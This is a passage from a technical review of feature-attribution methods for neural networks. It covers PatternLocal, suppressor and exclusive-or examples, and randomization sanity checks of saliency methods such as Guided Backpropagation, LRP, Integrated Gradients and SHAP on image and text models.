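They also found that explanations could differ greatly between types of model trained on the same problem. Two accurate models can use different pixels, so these differences aren't necessarily a fault in the methods. One of the benchmark's measures allows for this by calculating only the share of the total score that falls on correct pixels, so a model can ignore some of them without lowering its result.

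### PatternLocal

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, adapted the pattern to nonlinear models. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with a linear approximation of the model around the input, such as the one LIME fits. It weights the training examples by how close they are to the input, then calculates each feature's covariance with the approximation's output. Each feature's score is this covariance divided by the sum of the output's variance and a constant added for stability. The method uses the approximation's output instead of the true labels because scores based on the labels would explain the task rather than the model.

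They illustrate it with two independent signals, u1 and u2, and a distractor d:

x1 = u1 + d,  x2 = u2 − d,  x3 = d.

The class depends on the sign of u1·u2, and the model recovers this product as f = (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3). The gradient of f is (u2, u1, u1 − u2), which gives the suppressor x3 a nonzero score unless u1 = u2. If w is this gradient, PatternLocal gives x3 a score proportional to w1 − w2 + w3 = u2 − u1 + (u1 − u2) = 0.

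The suppressor's score is exactly zero only if the weighting is so broad that almost all examples count as close, because the derivation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. With a very narrow weighting, the nearby examples vary about equally in every direction, so the scores become proportional to the gradient again. For example, let u1 = 2 and u2 = 1, and let the signals and the distractor have variances of 1. The gradient is (1, 2, 1), and a very broad weighting gives scores in the ratio 1 : 2 : 0. A Gaussian weighting with a standard deviation of 1 gives 7 : 11 : 2, so the suppressor still gets a nonzero score. Users therefore have to trade off removing suppressors against describing the model near the input.

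Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on three of the four XAI-TRIS problems, leaving out the multiplicative one. It clearly beat all other methods on the exclusive-or problem. It also did so when the shapes moved around on independent noise, but when they moved around on smoothed noise, the edge detectors did as well or better. In another experiment on the exclusive-or problem, the researchers gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. Every other method got worse, while PatternLocal stayed about the same. Only the strength of the suppressors changed, so this is the best evidence that PatternLocal works for the intended reason.

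The comparison still favours PatternLocal, because the researchers tuned each method's settings by comparing its heat maps with the correct pixels on a separate set of images. PatternLocal had four settings to tune, while the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and Guided Backpropagation had none. A user with a real dataset does not know which pixels are correct, and would have to choose the weighting another way.

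The results were worse on brain scans with artificial lesions, where the model had to tell compact lesions from irregular ones. The main measure was how far the importance in a heat map would have to move to match the lesions (lower is better). PatternLocal scored 0.166, worse than Integrated Gradients at 0.101 and even an edge detector at 0.131. The researchers then kept only importance values above 0.9 on a scale up to 1 because, they argued, users look mainly at the most important regions. PatternLocal then had the best score, 0.102, against 0.166 for Integrated Gradients. But 83% of PatternLocal's remaining importance lay outside the lesions, compared with 54% for Integrated Gradients. The paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks is therefore too strong.

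Haufe also co-authored the papers that proposed the property, built the linear benchmark and XAI-TRIS, and introduced PatternLocal. That doesn't make the results wrong, but tests by researchers who don't share this view of importance would be valuable.

### When a debugger needs to know about a suppressor

An engineer may have good reason to want a non-zero score for a suppressor. Suppose that in the two-feature example, the sensor for x2 breaks and always reads zero. The model then outputs x1, which is y + e, and its mean squared error rises from 0 to 1, which is no better than always guessing zero. The engineer could have learned that the model relies on x2 from interventional SHAP's score of −2, but not from PatternAttribution's score of zero.

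*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* concedes that it may be useful to know which inputs strongly influence a model, for example in debugging. But it argues that this isn't enough without knowing about the training data, because correlated features can't vary independently in normal use. A broken sensor is an exception, since it changes one input without changing the others.

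Haufe and colleagues replied in 2026 that different users need different explanations. A regulator may want to know whether a protected attribute unduly affects hiring decisions, a doctor whether a model relies on biologically irrelevant features, and a developer which features the model uses. They argue that no single explanation can answer all three questions. They recommend first establishing what users need to know, then formally defining a correct answer, and only then designing a method.

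This is a good reply, but it weakens the paper's claim that the statistical association property is necessary for all the common purposes of feature attribution, including diagnosing and correcting models. In the paper's own example, a developer wants to find and remove unused features. A method with the property would give x2 a score of zero, and a developer who therefore removed x2 would damage the model. The property is necessary for learning about the target but harmful for finding out which features the model uses.

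Haufe and colleagues make a stronger argument about interventions. Following a counterfactual explanation may mean changing a suppressor or a symptom of the disease, which can alter the model's output without helping the patient. They accept using such explanations to change the output, but consider it irresponsible to use them to try to change the real-world target.

### Features that matter only together

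A more serious problem arises when information lies in the combination of features. Let x1 and x2 be independent, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let y = x1·x2. This is an exclusive-or task, like the one in XAI-TRIS. Given x1 alone, y is still equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the same is true of x2, so each feature is independent of y. The property therefore requires both features to get a score of zero, even though together they determine y.

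For the model f = x1·x2 and the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0, so completeness requires the scores to add up to 1. SHAP gives each feature 1/2, which seems sensible. The pattern and the feature importance ranking measure give both features zero, which violates completeness. They miss the interaction because they relate one feature at a time to the output, which is also why they pass the suppressor test.

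This affects the benchmarks too. Clark and colleagues state that the correct pixels in their exclusive-or problem are those that depend statistically on the target. But each shape is added to the background in half the images of each class and subtracted in the other half, so no single pixel depends statistically on the class. Similarly, in the example that introduces PatternLocal, x1 and x2 are just as independent of the class as the suppressor x3. Under the property, PatternLocal's non-zero scores for x1 and x2 are therefore errors, although the method's designers clearly wanted them.

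The linear benchmark's paper acknowledges that the information may lie only in dependencies between features, and leaves a better definition to future work. Wilming and colleagues also call for clear definitions of importance in more complex settings. The 2026 paper doesn't discuss the exclusive-or case directly. The closest it comes is saying that the property is necessary but not sufficient, but the exclusive-or case is a counterexample to the claim that it is necessary. The paper's example of scientific discovery is a disease that depends on a complex interaction of unknown genetic factors. If that interaction were a pure exclusive-or, a method with the property would miss every gene involved.

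Extending the definition of importance to features that are associated with the target only once other features are known would also count suppressors as important. In the two-feature example, x2 is independent of y but becomes informative once x1 is known, and the same is true of x2 in the exclusive-or task. A rule based only on whether x2 is associated with y, alone or given x1, therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

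Clark and colleagues use a looser definition elsewhere in their paper, under which a feature also counts as important if it is associated with the target "by construction". This separates the two cases, because x2 helps to determine y in the exclusive-or task but only contaminates a measurement of y in the other. Benchmark designers can apply this definition because they know how the data were generated, but people who use attribution for scientific discovery are often still trying to find that out.

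## Experiments that randomize the weights or the labels

Benchmarks with known answers need artificial data. Researchers often judged new methods by how convincing their heat maps looked, so Adebayo and colleagues wanted a check that works on any trained network. Their two tests randomize either the network's weights or its training labels, both of which an explanation should depend on, and measure how much the heat maps change.

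### Randomizing the weights

The parameter randomization test explains the same image twice, once with the trained network and once with a copy in which random numbers replace some or all of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues did this in two ways:

- In cascading randomization, they randomized the output layer, computed the explanation, then randomized the next layer down as well, and so on until nothing learned was left.
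- In independent randomization, they randomized one layer at a time and left all the others as trained, to find out which layers an explanation depends on.

For photographs, they used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and randomized it in 17 steps. They also used two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, each trained separately on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing).

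They compared the heat maps using four measures of similarity:

- the rank correlation of the scores, which reflects whether both maps order the pixels in the same way, from most negative to most positive;
- the rank correlation of the scores' absolute values, which ignores their signs;
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness patterns in small windows;
- the correlation between histograms of gradients (HOG), which describe the directions of edges in each part of a map.

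They used the last two only on ImageNet, because these suit natural photographs. To measure the similarity expected by chance, they compared heat maps for 50 ImageNet images with random noise. The average similarity was within 0.005 of zero on every measure, so a value of 0.3, for example, reflects real similarity.

### Shuffling the labels

The label randomization test compares explanations of the same test images from two networks, one trained on the true labels and one trained on shuffled labels. A large network can memorize shuffled labels, and Adebayo and colleagues trained each shuffled-label network until it predicted the shuffled label for more than 95% of its training examples. On new images, it did no better than random guessing. They ran this test only on the small networks, with MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

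If a method uses only the model and the input, shuffling the training labels can change its explanations only by changing the weights. For such methods, the label test is a second test of sensitivity to the weights, in which the comparison network has memorized its training data instead of having random weights. This also applies to PatternNet, which estimates its patterns from training inputs without their labels.

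A method that ignores the weights therefore fails both tests. But two networks trained on the same true labels can also produce different heat maps if they start from different random weights. A change under shuffled labels would be more informative if it were compared with this variation.

### Results by method

| Method | Weights randomized | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
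| GradCAM | Changes | Changes, with more disconnected regions |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change | Changes, but still highlights most of the digit |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, but the picture stays recognizable | Signs change, but the digit stays visible |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the gradient and GradCAM pass, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM fail. Guided GradCAM multiplies the maps of Guided Backpropagation and GradCAM pixel by pixel, and its maps also barely changed when the weights were randomized. Randomizing one layer at a time gave similar results to the cascade.

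The clearest failure came in estimating a child's age from a skeletal X-ray. For one X-ray, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable heat maps for a trained Inception v4 network and one with completely random weights. A radiologist convinced by the first map would have had just as much reason to trust the second.

GradCAM's pass is less clear than the summary suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed high throughout the cascade, close to that of Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM. This may be because GradCAM's maps are coarse and smooth, and SSIM compares images in small windows. Whether a method passes can therefore depend on the measure used.

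The result for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input also depends on the similarity measure. In the cascade on Inception v3, a bird was still recognizable in their heat maps after several blocks had random weights. The maps also remained similar to the originals by rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM and HOG. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

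### Why multiplying by the input keeps the picture visible

Both methods multiply by the input or by its difference from a baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets a score of zero whatever the weights are, so the dark background of a digit stays blank and the digit stands out.

The same difference between the measures appears even with a linear model. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are white (value 1) and the rest are black (value 0). Gradient times input gives each white pixel its weight and each black pixel zero. If we replace the weights with random ones, the white pixels' new scores are unrelated to their old ones. But the same pixels still have non-zero scores, so the rank correlation of absolute values is about 0.98 for a large image. The signed rank correlation averages zero, because each white pixel is equally likely to get a positive or a negative score.

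Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment, multiplying images by pairs of random vectors. The structure of the image dominated the result, especially when most of the image was black.

The scores may still be correct. A pixel with the same value in the baseline and the input can't have contributed to the change in output between them, so its score should be zero for any network. But a recognizable digit in the heat map isn't evidence that the network learned to recognize digits, because which pixels are bright may depend mostly on the input. The signs of the scores do give information about the weights.

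### Edges without any training

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses neither a trained model nor labels, so it would fail both tests completely. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with heat maps for the same ImageNet photographs and found striking similarities, most of all with Guided Backpropagation and its variants. Edges often coincide with the object in a photograph, so a viewer can easily think of a reason why the classifier would use them.

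To find out how a network could produce such pictures, they analyzed a very small one. It slides a single 3-by-3 filter across the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

l(x) = Σ ReLU((w ∗ x)ij),

where (w ∗ x)ij is the filter's output at position (i, j). The gradient for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLUs. Nine ReLUs receive input from that pixel, so the gradient depends only on which of those nine are active. In an area of uniform brightness, all nine are in the same state, and every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some may be active and others not, so the gradient changes.

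The effect appears with a single row of pixels, 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, and a filter with arbitrary weights. The filter's output at each pixel is twice the left neighbour, plus the pixel itself, minus twice the right neighbour. Away from the edge, this gives 1 on the dark side and 5 on the bright side, so the ReLUs are active. At the two pixels that meet at the edge, it gives −7 and −3, so the ReLUs are inactive. The gradient is 1 in both uniform areas, but −1, −2, 2 and 3 at the four pixels around the edge. The heat map therefore marks the edge even though the filter's weights were not learned.

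This analysis covers only one layer, and Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks. It also complicates the good result for the gradient, because the plain gradient highlights edges in this small network too. The gradient changes when the filter changes, but it still varies most from pixel to pixel near the edges.

### What a failure or a pass establishes

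If an explanation stays the same when the weights change, it can't help with a task that requires information about those weights, such as debugging the model. If it stays the same when the labels change, it can't help explain what the network learned about the relation between inputs and labels. Failing either test therefore rules out a method only for particular tasks. Adebayo and colleagues note that an explanation that doesn't depend on the weights may still depend on the network's architecture, and could be useful where only the architecture matters.

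Passing the tests establishes much less than failing them. A program that ignored the image and used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would produce completely different maps for the trained and randomized networks, so it would pass both tests without explaining anything. Sarpong and Commey similarly call the tests necessary but not sufficient.

The tests also don't replace the axioms, and a method that satisfies the axioms can still fail the tests. Suppose a method takes an edge detector's map, divides it by its total and multiplies it by f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. Its scores add up to that difference for every network, so it satisfies completeness. It also satisfies linearity, and it satisfies implementation invariance because it depends on the network only through its outputs. But changing the weights only rescales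 the map or reverses its signs, so the same edges stand out for every network.

Completeness ensures that the scores' total follows the model's output, but the map can look the same when the output changes. For f = x1 − x2 and the input (3, 2), Integrated Gradients gives the scores (3, −2), which total 1. If randomization reverses the signs of both weights, the scores become (−3, 2) and total −1, but a map of their absolute values stays the same. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to the range from −1 to 1 before displaying it, which hides the size of the total. They acknowledge this, but think it doesn't affect how people perceive the maps.

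Implementation invariance requires identical explanations only for networks that compute the same function. The randomization tests compare networks that compute different functions, so the axiom doesn't require their explanations to differ.

### Later tests of SHAP

Adebayo and colleagues cite SHAP and PatternNet but do not test PatternNet or any version of SHAP. Their appendix adds results for DeepLIFT, LRP and a method that perturbs the image.

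There is a theoretical reason to expect SHAP to behave somewhat like Integrated Gradients. On a linear model, interventional SHAP gives a pixel close to its average value a score near zero whatever the weights are, so part of the input image can remain visible in the attribution map after the weights are randomized.

The available experiments are more favourable to SHAP, though they are small. *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) applied Kernel SHAP and GradCAM to networks that classify skin lesions. Both methods' heat maps changed as the researchers randomized the weights of progressively lower layers. In one control, running Kernel SHAP twice on the same network and image gave an average SSIM of 0.92, because the method samples coalitions at random. In another, SSIM varied by 20% on average for both methods across three networks with the same overall performance. Part of any difference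 between heat maps can therefore come from sampling or ordinary differences in training.

*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) randomized only the last layer of a network and measured the rank correlation between explanations before and after for seven methods. The correlation was lowest for SHAP, at 0.11, and highest for leaving out one feature at a time, at 0.49. It was 0.30 for both the gradient and Integrated Gradients. SHAP was therefore quite sensitive to the last layer, but a lower correlation doesn't make an explanation better, and sampling noise can lower it too. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (2022) raises this objection to the test in general.

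The widest comparison of SHAP variants is by Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*. They trained a small convolutional network to detect crosses among other coloured shapes and then randomized all its weights. They tested four versions of SHAP:

- GradientExplainer, which extends Integrated Gradients to several baselines drawn from the data;
- DeepExplainer, which builds on DeepLIFT;
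- PartitionExplainer, which treats groups of pixels as players;
- h-Shap, their own method, which repeatedly divides the image into quarters and examines only the quarters with high enough Shapley values.

They report that all four passed, along with LIME and GradCAM, because the heat maps degraded completely. Their evidence is a set of example images from one simple network, with no similarity measure. The GradientExplainer result is still interesting, because Integrated Gradients kept the outline of the input in the original experiments. The difference suggests that the outcome may depend on the baseline and the images as well as the method.

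### Other networks, including transformers

The outcome of a randomization test also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues tested Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, on three object-detection networks. They scored the change in the heat maps by eye on six criteria, using 15 random detections. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the Integrated Gradients methods scored 5 and the Guided Backpropagation methods scored 1. The researchers conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the explanation method.

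Guided Backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because it is identical to the plain gradient on that network. The two methods differ only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. We therefore can't assume that Guided Backpropagation's failure on Inception v3 extends to networks with other activation functions, which include many transformers.

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines information from them using attention, a set of weighted averages whose weights depend on the image. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) applies cascading randomization to one such network, ViT-B/16, and to two convolutional networks. On ViT-B/16, the heat maps that changed least came from a version of LRP that treats positive and negative contributions separately. At the end of the cascade, their absolute values still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with those of the original heat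 maps. For another version of LRP on the convolutional network VGG-16, the correlation was 0.341.

Some of the remaining similarity for ViT-B/16 may come from learned parts that the researchers didn't randomize, including the weights that determine the attention and the information about each patch's position. This can't explain the result for VGG-16, where they randomized every layer.

*Playing the Network Backward* also compares the calculations behind the maps. It represents LRP's backward pass as a set of random paths from the output to the input and measures how much the distribution of paths changes when the weights are randomized. The randomized network's paths had almost nothing in common with the trained network's, even where the heat maps remained similar. So LRP's calculation depends on the weights, but much of that dependence disappears when the method adds up the paths that end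 at each pixel. The paper rightly concludes that such a map still fails the original test and isn't adequate for debugging, since users receive only the map.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, designed a transformer whose prediction is a sum of separate contributions from the patches. These contributions also serve as its heat map. When they randomized the weights cumulatively, layer by layer, the correlations with the original map fell below 0.5 and then levelled off. They took this as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. The additive design is a better reason to believe this than the test, since a method can pass the test with incorrect scores.

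These two papers also judge similar numbers differently. Jeanneret and colleagues consider correlations below 0.5 low enough to pass, while *Playing the Network Backward* treats 0.454 as a failure. Both values are well above the near-zero similarity that Adebayo and colleagues measured against random noise, and the original test has no pass cut-off.

The choice of measure can matter more when every score is positive, as in many transformer heat maps. The maps (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they rank the patches in opposite orders and their rank correlation is −1. *qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026), a study of small transformers for medical images, includes 168 parameter randomization checks and reports several measures when comparing heat maps. A separate comparison of 3,600 maps before and after converting the models to lower numerical precision found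 an average cosine similarity of 0.99996, a rank correlation of 0.994, and an overlap of 0.969 between the top 10% of patches. The maps were very similar on every measure, but cosine similarity was the least sensitive to the remaining differences.

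## Why some methods ignore the weights, and how far these tests can be trusted

When researchers randomize the later layers of a network, Guided Backpropagation and many versions of LRP still produce almost the same heat map. Since 2018, researchers have traced this mathematically to the rules these methods use to send scores backwards. Others have questioned the randomization tests themselves, because a good explanation may have reason to stay similar, and a heat map can change just because the method is noisy.

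### How a network with random weights can copy an image

Guided Backpropagation differs from the gradient only in setting negative signals to zero during the backward pass. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) shows that this change can make the method copy its input.

The analysis covers a network with one layer of random convolutional filters, a ReLU, and an output layer that also has random weights. A filter w is active on an image patch p if w·p is positive. For each patch, Guided Backpropagation adds up the active filters that have a positive weight to the chosen class. These filters all have a positive component along p. If there are enough of them, their other components cancel out and the sum points along p. The map then reproduces the image patch by patch. It does so for every class, because about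 half of each class's output weights are positive.

The gradient adds up the same active filters, as well as active filters with negative output weights. The two groups cancel on average and leave random noise.

The copy isn't quite exact. For normally distributed weights, the filters active on p average to a multiple of p/|p|, which has the direction of the patch but not its length. Faint patches therefore come out stronger than they are in the image.

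Larger patches need more filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of 1,000 filters are enough for patches of 3 by 3 colour pixels. In a fully connected network, every neuron takes the whole image as its patch, and a hidden layer of 4,096 neurons gave only noise. Even with 70,000 neurons and a smaller image, the picture was poorer than the one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

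Training makes the copy less complete. The first layer of a trained network mostly detects edges, so patches without edges activate few filters and are missing from the map, and later layers filter out more. But the filtering is almost the same for every class. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes. The two gradient maps differed much more than the two Guided Backpropagation maps, both in a trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

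In another experiment, the researchers kept the trained weights up to the start of the last convolutional block and randomized everything above it. Guided Backpropagation's map looked much as it did for the fully trained network, but randomizing only the first layer made the map blurry. The method therefore depends on the weights, but mainly on the early ones. Nie and colleagues' claim that its maps are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions is too strong, because the early layers help determine those decisions.

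Sixt and colleagues confirmed that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code kept the maps of Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM identical when the randomization reached the early layers, which is another reason to qualify the original result. The X-ray example, which compared a trained network with a completely random one, may have the same problem. The failure for later layers still holds, because Sixt and colleagues reproduced it with different software.

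### Why the later layers stop mattering

A common version of LRP passes back only positive contributions. Each layer on the way back then multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries, so the whole backward pass multiplies them by a product of such matrices. Sixt and colleagues prove that the columns of this product become parallel as the number of matrices grows, provided the matrices converge to a limit with no column of zeros and no two perpendicular columns.

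Suppose every layer's matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). We start with the scores (1, 0) to explain the first of two outputs, and with (0, 1) to explain the second. The results are the two columns of the product of the layers' matrices.

| Layers | Rows of the product | Cosine between columns | Shares when explaining output 1 | Shares when explaining output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 0.80 | 67%, 33% | 33%, 67% |
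| 2 | (5, 4), (4, 5) | 0.976 | 56%, 44% | 44%, 56% |
| 3 | (14, 13), (13, 14) | 0.997 | 52%, 48% | 48%, 52% |

The two explanations clearly differ after one layer but are almost the same after three. Each new column mixes the old columns in non-negative amounts, so it lies between them, and the range of directions can only shrink. Once the columns are parallel, the layers above can change the size of the scores but not their pattern.

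Negative entries can prevent this, but they don't always. With rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), the columns stay perpendicular no matter how many layers there are. With rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), however, the columns end up pointing in nearly opposite directions, so the maps for the two outputs differ mainly in sign.

The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues simulated products of random non-negative matrices with layer sizes like those of VGG-16. The columns of the product became parallel exponentially fast, and their directions were indistinguishable at the computer's precision after seven multiplications. Convolutional layers converge more slowly than dense ones because each neuron is connected to only part of the image.

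They then ran three tests on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small image classifier, using 200 images. The first was the cascading weight randomization. The second compared the maps for the correct class and a random class, without changing the network. The third propagated two random vectors back from a given layer towards the input and measured the cosine between them along the way.

| Method | Treatment of negative values | Result |
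|---|---|---|
| LRP with positive contributions only, deep Taylor decomposition | Removes them | Converges, as the theorem predicts |
| LRP with positive contributions counted twice and negative ones once | Keeps them, with less weight | Converges |
| PatternNet | Keeps them, but the patterns share a main direction | Converges, among the fastest |
| PatternAttribution | Keeps them | Converges more slowly |
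| Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet | Sets negative signals to zero | Converges, though the theorem doesn't cover it |
| Basic LRP, DeepLIFT | Keeps them and lets them mix with positive values | Doesn't converge |

The cosine typically reached at least 0.99 for the converging methods, though convergence on VGG-16 was weaker for a version of LRP that gives negative contributions a large weight. The converging methods' maps for the correct class and a random class had an SSIM very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, LRP gave almost identical explanations for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

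The best evidence for the theory comes from a modified DeepLIFT. The usual version lets positive and negative scores influence each other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues blocked this interaction without changing the network, the modified version converged too.

They also examined a popular compromise, which uses basic LRP in the dense layers and a converging version in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, changing the weights only makes some regions of its maps stronger and others weaker, because the convolutional layers still produce the same fine detail in each region.

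### PatternAttribution and the question of frozen patterns

PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by the matching entry of a pattern. The products can be negative, and Sixt and colleagues couldn't prove that the method must converge. They relied instead on measurements in VGG-16, where one direction dominates each layer's matrix much more after this multiplication than before it. In some layers, the dominant directions of neighbouring matrices also line up, which reinforces them. The researchers acknowledge that they analyzed only one set of pattern matrices. Patterns estimated on other data or for another network might behave differently.

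It is also unclear how to run a weight test on a method that has estimated something, such as a pattern, from the old weights. In the two-feature example, the model f(x) = x1 − x2 has the pattern (1, 0). If randomization changes the weights to (1, 1), a pattern estimated for the new model is (0.6, 0.4), the same as for the hidden neuron x1 + x2 in the two-layer version of the example.

For the input (3, 2), the new output is 5. PatternAttribution gives the scores (3, 2) with the new pattern and (5, 0) with the old one. After rescaling, (5, 0) looks the same as the original map, (1, 0). The method would therefore pass the test with re-estimated patterns and fail with frozen ones. The problem is worse for PatternNet, because its backward pass uses patterns in place of weights. With frozen patterns, new weights can change its map only by changing the model's output or which ReLUs are active.

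Re-estimating the patterns is fairer, because they are part of the explanation and a user with a new model would have to estimate new ones. Sixt and colleagues don't say whether they did this, but their computing time suggests that they froze the patterns. Kindermans and colleagues needed three to four hours on four graphics processors to estimate the patterns of VGG-16 once, so repeating this for each of its 16 layers would take about 48 to 64 hours. Sixt and colleagues ran all their experiments in about a day on two graphics cards. This is only indirect evidence, since they could have used fewer images or randomized several layers at a time.

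Whether the patterns are frozen or re-estimated matters less when only the later layers are randomized. A neuron's pattern depends on its own weights and the inputs it receives, and randomizing the layers above changes neither, so the lower layers have the same patterns under both protocols. The test with random vectors, which changes no weights, showed that these lower layers turn almost any signal from above into nearly the same direction. PatternAttribution's insensitivity to the last layers is therefore probably real. Once the randomization reaches the early layers, however, the method could fail with frozen patterns but pass with re-estimated ones.

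### Alignment with the input

The theory of image copying applies to Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet, and the theorem about non-negative matrices applies to LRP. Yet all three methods produce similar maps, especially on random networks. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) propose a single cause for the behavior of all three in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*.

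For example, a layer with input (2, 1) and two active neurons with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) outputs 2 and 1. Any backward pass through this layer sums the two weight vectors, each multiplied by the signal arriving at its neuron.

| Signals from above | Resulting map | Cosine with the input |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 0.32 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.95 |
| (2, 1), the neurons' own outputs | (2, 1) | 1 |

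The gradient can receive signals like those in the first row. Rules that remove negative terms produce signals closer to those in the second. Zheng and colleagues call these negative filtering rules and prove that they make the backward signal point more towards the layer's input. The third row shows why the effect builds up. If the signal reaching a layer already resembles that layer's activity, the signal passed down resembles the layer's input even more closely, and that input is the activity of the next layer down. Randomizing the weights in the upper layers doesn't interrupt this process, so it changes little.

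The proof of this cascade assumes that the neurons' weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long. That is nearly true of random weights in a large network but less true of trained ones. In VGG-16, using the modified rules in more layers made the maps more similar to the image, and the similarity was greater for random weights than for trained ones.

Zheng and colleagues also tested their account against the earlier ones by drawing random weights from three distributions. Two of these favour no direction, and only one of those two is normal. The maps aligned well with the image for both, and considerably less well for the third distribution. Zheng and colleagues say that the theory of Nie and colleagues predicts this result wrongly. But that theory covers only normal weights, so the result extends it rather than contradicting it.

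One test of the convergence theory deleted most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomizing them, keeping only 0.25% of the incoming connections in one dense layer. Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad (a stricter variant of it) and LRP then lost much of their content, which supports the idea that randomization leaves the alignment in place while deletion breaks it. But deletion creates matrices with columns of zeros and perpendicular columns, which the theorem of Sixt and colleagues excludes. It may also stop any signal from reaching large parts of the image. The experiment therefore doesn't show which of the two theories is right. The alignment account also doesn't cover PatternNet or PatternAttribution.

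Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show what information from the input the model uses, not how important each pixel is. They fed Guided Backpropagation's maps back into a small image classifier and found that the classifier was more often right on images where the map alone led to nearly the same decision as the original. This offers some support for their conclusion and suggests that the maps contain something useful about trained networks. It doesn't make the maps explanations of a particular class, and for a random network the same procedure returns an image that the network has learned nothing about.

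### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that a method for debugging should depend on the model, but they doubt that the original experiments show which methods do. A correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit in an MNIST image, but a map for a random network may highlight it too, because the image contains nothing else. Similar maps may then be due to the image rather than the method. ImageNet photographs, which usually have one centred object, could cause the same problem.

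The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained model learned and which images the researchers use for the comparison. Yona and Greenfeld therefore compare models on several tasks, including artificial ones where the correct map should look different from a random network's.

- For one task, they deleted the bottom half of half the digits and trained a network to recognize which images were incomplete.
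- For another, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit, each with 99% accuracy.
- For the third, they placed two small ImageNet photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from the first of two groups of classes, so the network had to find the espresso and ignore the baboon. Its accuracy was about 77%.

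Guided Backpropagation's maps differed visibly between the trained and random networks on all three tasks. On the second and third tasks, both Guided Backpropagation and the gradient highlighted the object that determined the label. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomization test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other.

The task with added shapes also improves on the label randomization test. Both networks are trained on the same images but with different, meaningful labels, and the researchers know what each map should highlight. A change to the expected map, unlike a change under shuffled labels, is therefore evidence that the method is right.

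The evidence is a set of example maps, with no measure of their similarity. It also doesn't address the problem with the later layers, because the comparison is with a completely random network. A network trained to ignore baboons may filter them out in its early layers, and Nie and colleagues had already found that Guided Backpropagation responds to those layers. The new tasks show that the method isn't just an edge detector, but they don't show that it can explain why the network chose espresso over banana.

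Tests on ordinary tasks are also worth keeping, because someone who explains an ImageNet classifier works with ImageNet photographs. If a method's maps of those photographs look the same with trained and random weights, that person can't use them to tell whether the network has learned anything, even if the method works better on pairs of pictures.

### Images, text and the multiplication by the input

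The type of data also matters. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested Integrated Gradients with and without its final multiplication by x − x′. On an Inception image classifier, the maps with the multiplication still showed the outlines of the image after they had randomized many layers. The maps without it looked random from the third randomized block onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was about half that of the maps with it. This supports the earlier explanation that the multiplication keeps the picture visible.

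They then tested BERT, a transformer for text, after training it to recognize positive and negative film reviews. The scores from both versions of Integrated Gradients changed completely, with a typical cosine similarity near zero. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers summed the scores over that list to get one score per word. The list has no visible outline to preserve, and positive and negative scores cancel in the sum.

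Part of the contrast between images and text arises because Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. They also report signed rank correlation for both, and its typical value was close to zero for images and text under both versions of the method. The study is also small. Its main results come from ten random draws of the weights per layer for a single input, and the appendix gives averages over ten inputs.

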